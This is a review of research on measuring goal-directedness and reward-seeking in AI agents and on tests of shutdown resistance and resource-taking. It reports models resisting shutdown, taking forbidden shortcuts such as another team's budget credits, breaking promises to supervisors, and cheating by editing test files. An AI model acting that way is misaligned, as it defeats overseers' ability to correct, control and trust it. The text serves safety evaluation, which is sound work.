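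"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent has to reach the far corner without the wind blowing it over a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as its actions became more random. When the goal was enlarged from one square to as many as four, optimal agents scored lower for the true goal, since reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the agents headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal fit their behaviour better than the true one.

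MEG can also make a subgoal look like a final goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. For instance, if the robot's decisions this morning affect this afternoon's cleaning only through its battery charge, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the charge as towards the cleaning.

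If utility can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, including one that makes a robot twitch forever. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be impractical for large systems. MacDermott and colleagues think studying a network's internal workings could eventually work better. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural and internal tests by changing an agent's environment and checking whether its internal activations contain goal-relevant information. Finding such information would show that the agent has it, but not that the agent acts on it.

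### Comparing an agent with policies drawn at random

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, measures goal-directedness by comparing two procedures for generating policies. The first draws many reward functions at random and finds an optimal or nearly optimal policy for each. The second draws many policies at random, without using a reward function. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the first procedure divided by its probability under the second. In practice, a classifier estimates the probability $p$ that a policy came from the first procedure, and the ratio is $p/(1-p)$. This method requires neither a known goal nor a search for the goal that best fits the policy.

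The cleaning robot has four policies, so a random draw picks each with probability 1/4. If the robot is very patient and rewards are independent and identically distributed, each of its three destinations is best for a third of reward functions. The two policies that power down share the third for which being powered down is best.

| Policy at the dock | Probability from random rewards | Probability from random policies | Ratio |
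|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the kitchen | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1.33 |
| Head for the office | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1.33 |
| Power down (each of two policies) | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0.67 |

A robot that stays on therefore scores twice as high as one that powers down, even if an engineer wrote both policies as fixed lists of moves.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions, and trained classifiers to recognise the policies that came from rewards. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put, followed by how many other states it could move to from the states it visited. Policies scored higher if they stayed put less and could move to more states. Xu and Rivera take this as a sign that their metric captures properties expected of goal-directed agents, including power-seeking. But they draw their examples from the same kind of random reward functions that Turner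 and colleagues studied, so one would expect the correlation, and it isn't independent evidence that systems with goals seek power.

They also fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token of text, and others from only one or ten randomly chosen tokens per example, as a rough analogue of sparse reward. A classifier using the models' internal activations could usually place new versions in the right order, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. This shows that the type of training leaves a detectable trace, but it doesn't establish whether either type of model pursues a goal.

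The Blocksworld score needs a known goal and an estimate of the agent's ability. MEG works with a known goal or a class of possible goals. Xu and Rivera's ratio doesn't need a particular goal, but, like formal power, it depends on the distribution of reward functions.

### Whether training makes reward the goal

A capable system might pursue the reward used in training. Seeking reward usually looks the same as doing what the developer wants, so *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

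Researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The styles are trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Both copies then write code, and the difference in how often they use a style shows whether the grader's or the users' preference influences the model more.

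The documents have to make clear that the two preferences conflict, because in early trials that described only one party's wishes, the models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because models may recognise the test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated such a prompt as a test and wrote the code in the users' style.

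The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then took four checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence relative to every other party grew during training. The balance between the other parties changed comparatively little.

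Another experiment tested the model's honesty by having it promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, even though it could finish the job only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at about the higher rate before it read any documents. The difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

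Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average shift in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version that cheated. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

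These results suggest that reward-seeking is a matter of degree and depends on the training and the situation. The late checkpoint changed its behaviour when it learned something new about what the grader wanted, so we cannot assume that reward only shapes habits. The early checkpoint responded much less to its beliefs about the grader, which would be hard to explain if reinforcement learning made reward a system's goal by definition.

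Applying a power-seeking theorem would also require knowing why the model seeks the grader's approval. Approval might be its final goal, or a way to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and their test can't distinguish them. A model that seeks approval only for the current task may have little reason to resist shutdown afterwards, whereas one protecting a lasting goal would have more.

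The evidence for a rise during training also comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up didn't work. This makes the failed replication on Olmo 3 hard to interpret.

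### Tests of shutdown and resource-taking

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether language-model agents take the kinds of shortcuts on Bostrom's list. They built seven office-like tasks in a computer terminal. In one, an agent must keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall and can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it must finish an analysis before its virtual machine closes and can tamper with the shutdown controls. Each task has an official procedure, and the prompt never suggests the shortcut.

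Ten models attempted each task three times under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 attempts. They took the shortcut in 86 (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The frequency varied widely between conditions. The counts below, each out of 210 attempts, are derived from the differences the researchers report.

| Condition | Attempts that used the shortcut |
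|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, but the task is critical | 4 |
| Policy vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful for the task | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Eighteen of the 86 cases came from conditions that permitted the shortcut, so the overall rate isn't a rate of disobedience. When the official route was blocked, agents used a forbidden shortcut about 18% of the time. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team's budget and remarked that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

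In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues ran a much larger test of shutdown alone. They inserted a request to stop into records of agents working on programming tasks, then observed what a model did next. The requests ranged from a plain stop instruction to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its real operator. Seven models each faced 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six versions of the request each inserted at ten points, for a total of 63,000 tests.

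Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had rates of at most 0.3% on all three.

When the researchers removed the signature check, Qwen's rate of resisting shutdown on Terminal-Bench 2 rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. The models may have had reason to resist, since an unsigned request to stop might be an attack. The researchers also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. A model that ignores unverified requests will therefore look resistant in the first test, even though the same behavior looks sensible in the second.

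### Assigned task, standing goal or neither

Much of the behaviour in *Instrumental Choices* seems to have served the assigned task. With permission held fixed, agents used the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. An agent with a standing goal of gathering resources or keeping itself running might have taken some of the permitted shortcuts even when they didn't help with the task. The researchers' review of the 86 cases is consistent with this, since the agent tried the official route first in 74 of them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that they recorded behaviour, not hidden goals, and found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

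The task also explains some of the refusals to stop. Among the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions, about 26% put the task first, and about 61% came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In another test, Kimi K3 was told to stop because of the budget, but it treated the order as a reason to hurry and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These are small examples of Russell's coffee argument, but they are rare, and a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

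Other cases fit neither explanation. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common stated reason, given in 39% of non-compliant responses, was that the request looked suspicious. In the developers' sessions, 18.5% came from models that agreed to stop but chose the command to postpone. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason, and an agent that just keeps working may not have noticed the request.

Ambiguous instructions can also make a model appear to pursue survival. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models working through a list of questions learned that the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. When the prompt also told models to comply with shutdown, the resistance rate was 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of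 the time when the prompt made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but only 2% of the time when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". A strong standing goal of survival shouldn't disappear when the wording changes, so conflicting instructions seem the better explanation, though the models may have had a weaker preference for continuing.

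None of these experiments was designed to detect a standing goal, and even the scoring rules can assume an assigned one. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), for example, uses a language model to check for unrequested subgoals "in service of achieving its assigned goal". *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) comes closer, because it tests whether models act on preferences that nobody assigned them. It reports a gap between preferences and behaviour across a range of recent models, but it didn't test the latest frontier models, and models might still act on their preferences in other settings.

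A better test would give the same system many unrelated tasks, and sometimes no task, and look for an outcome that it keeps bringing about even when that outcome doesn't help. As a complementary check, Biyani and colleagues propose running their shutdown tests on models deliberately trained to have misaligned goals. They also point out that their current method starts too late to catch some kinds of resistance, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a shutdown request would count as fully compliant.
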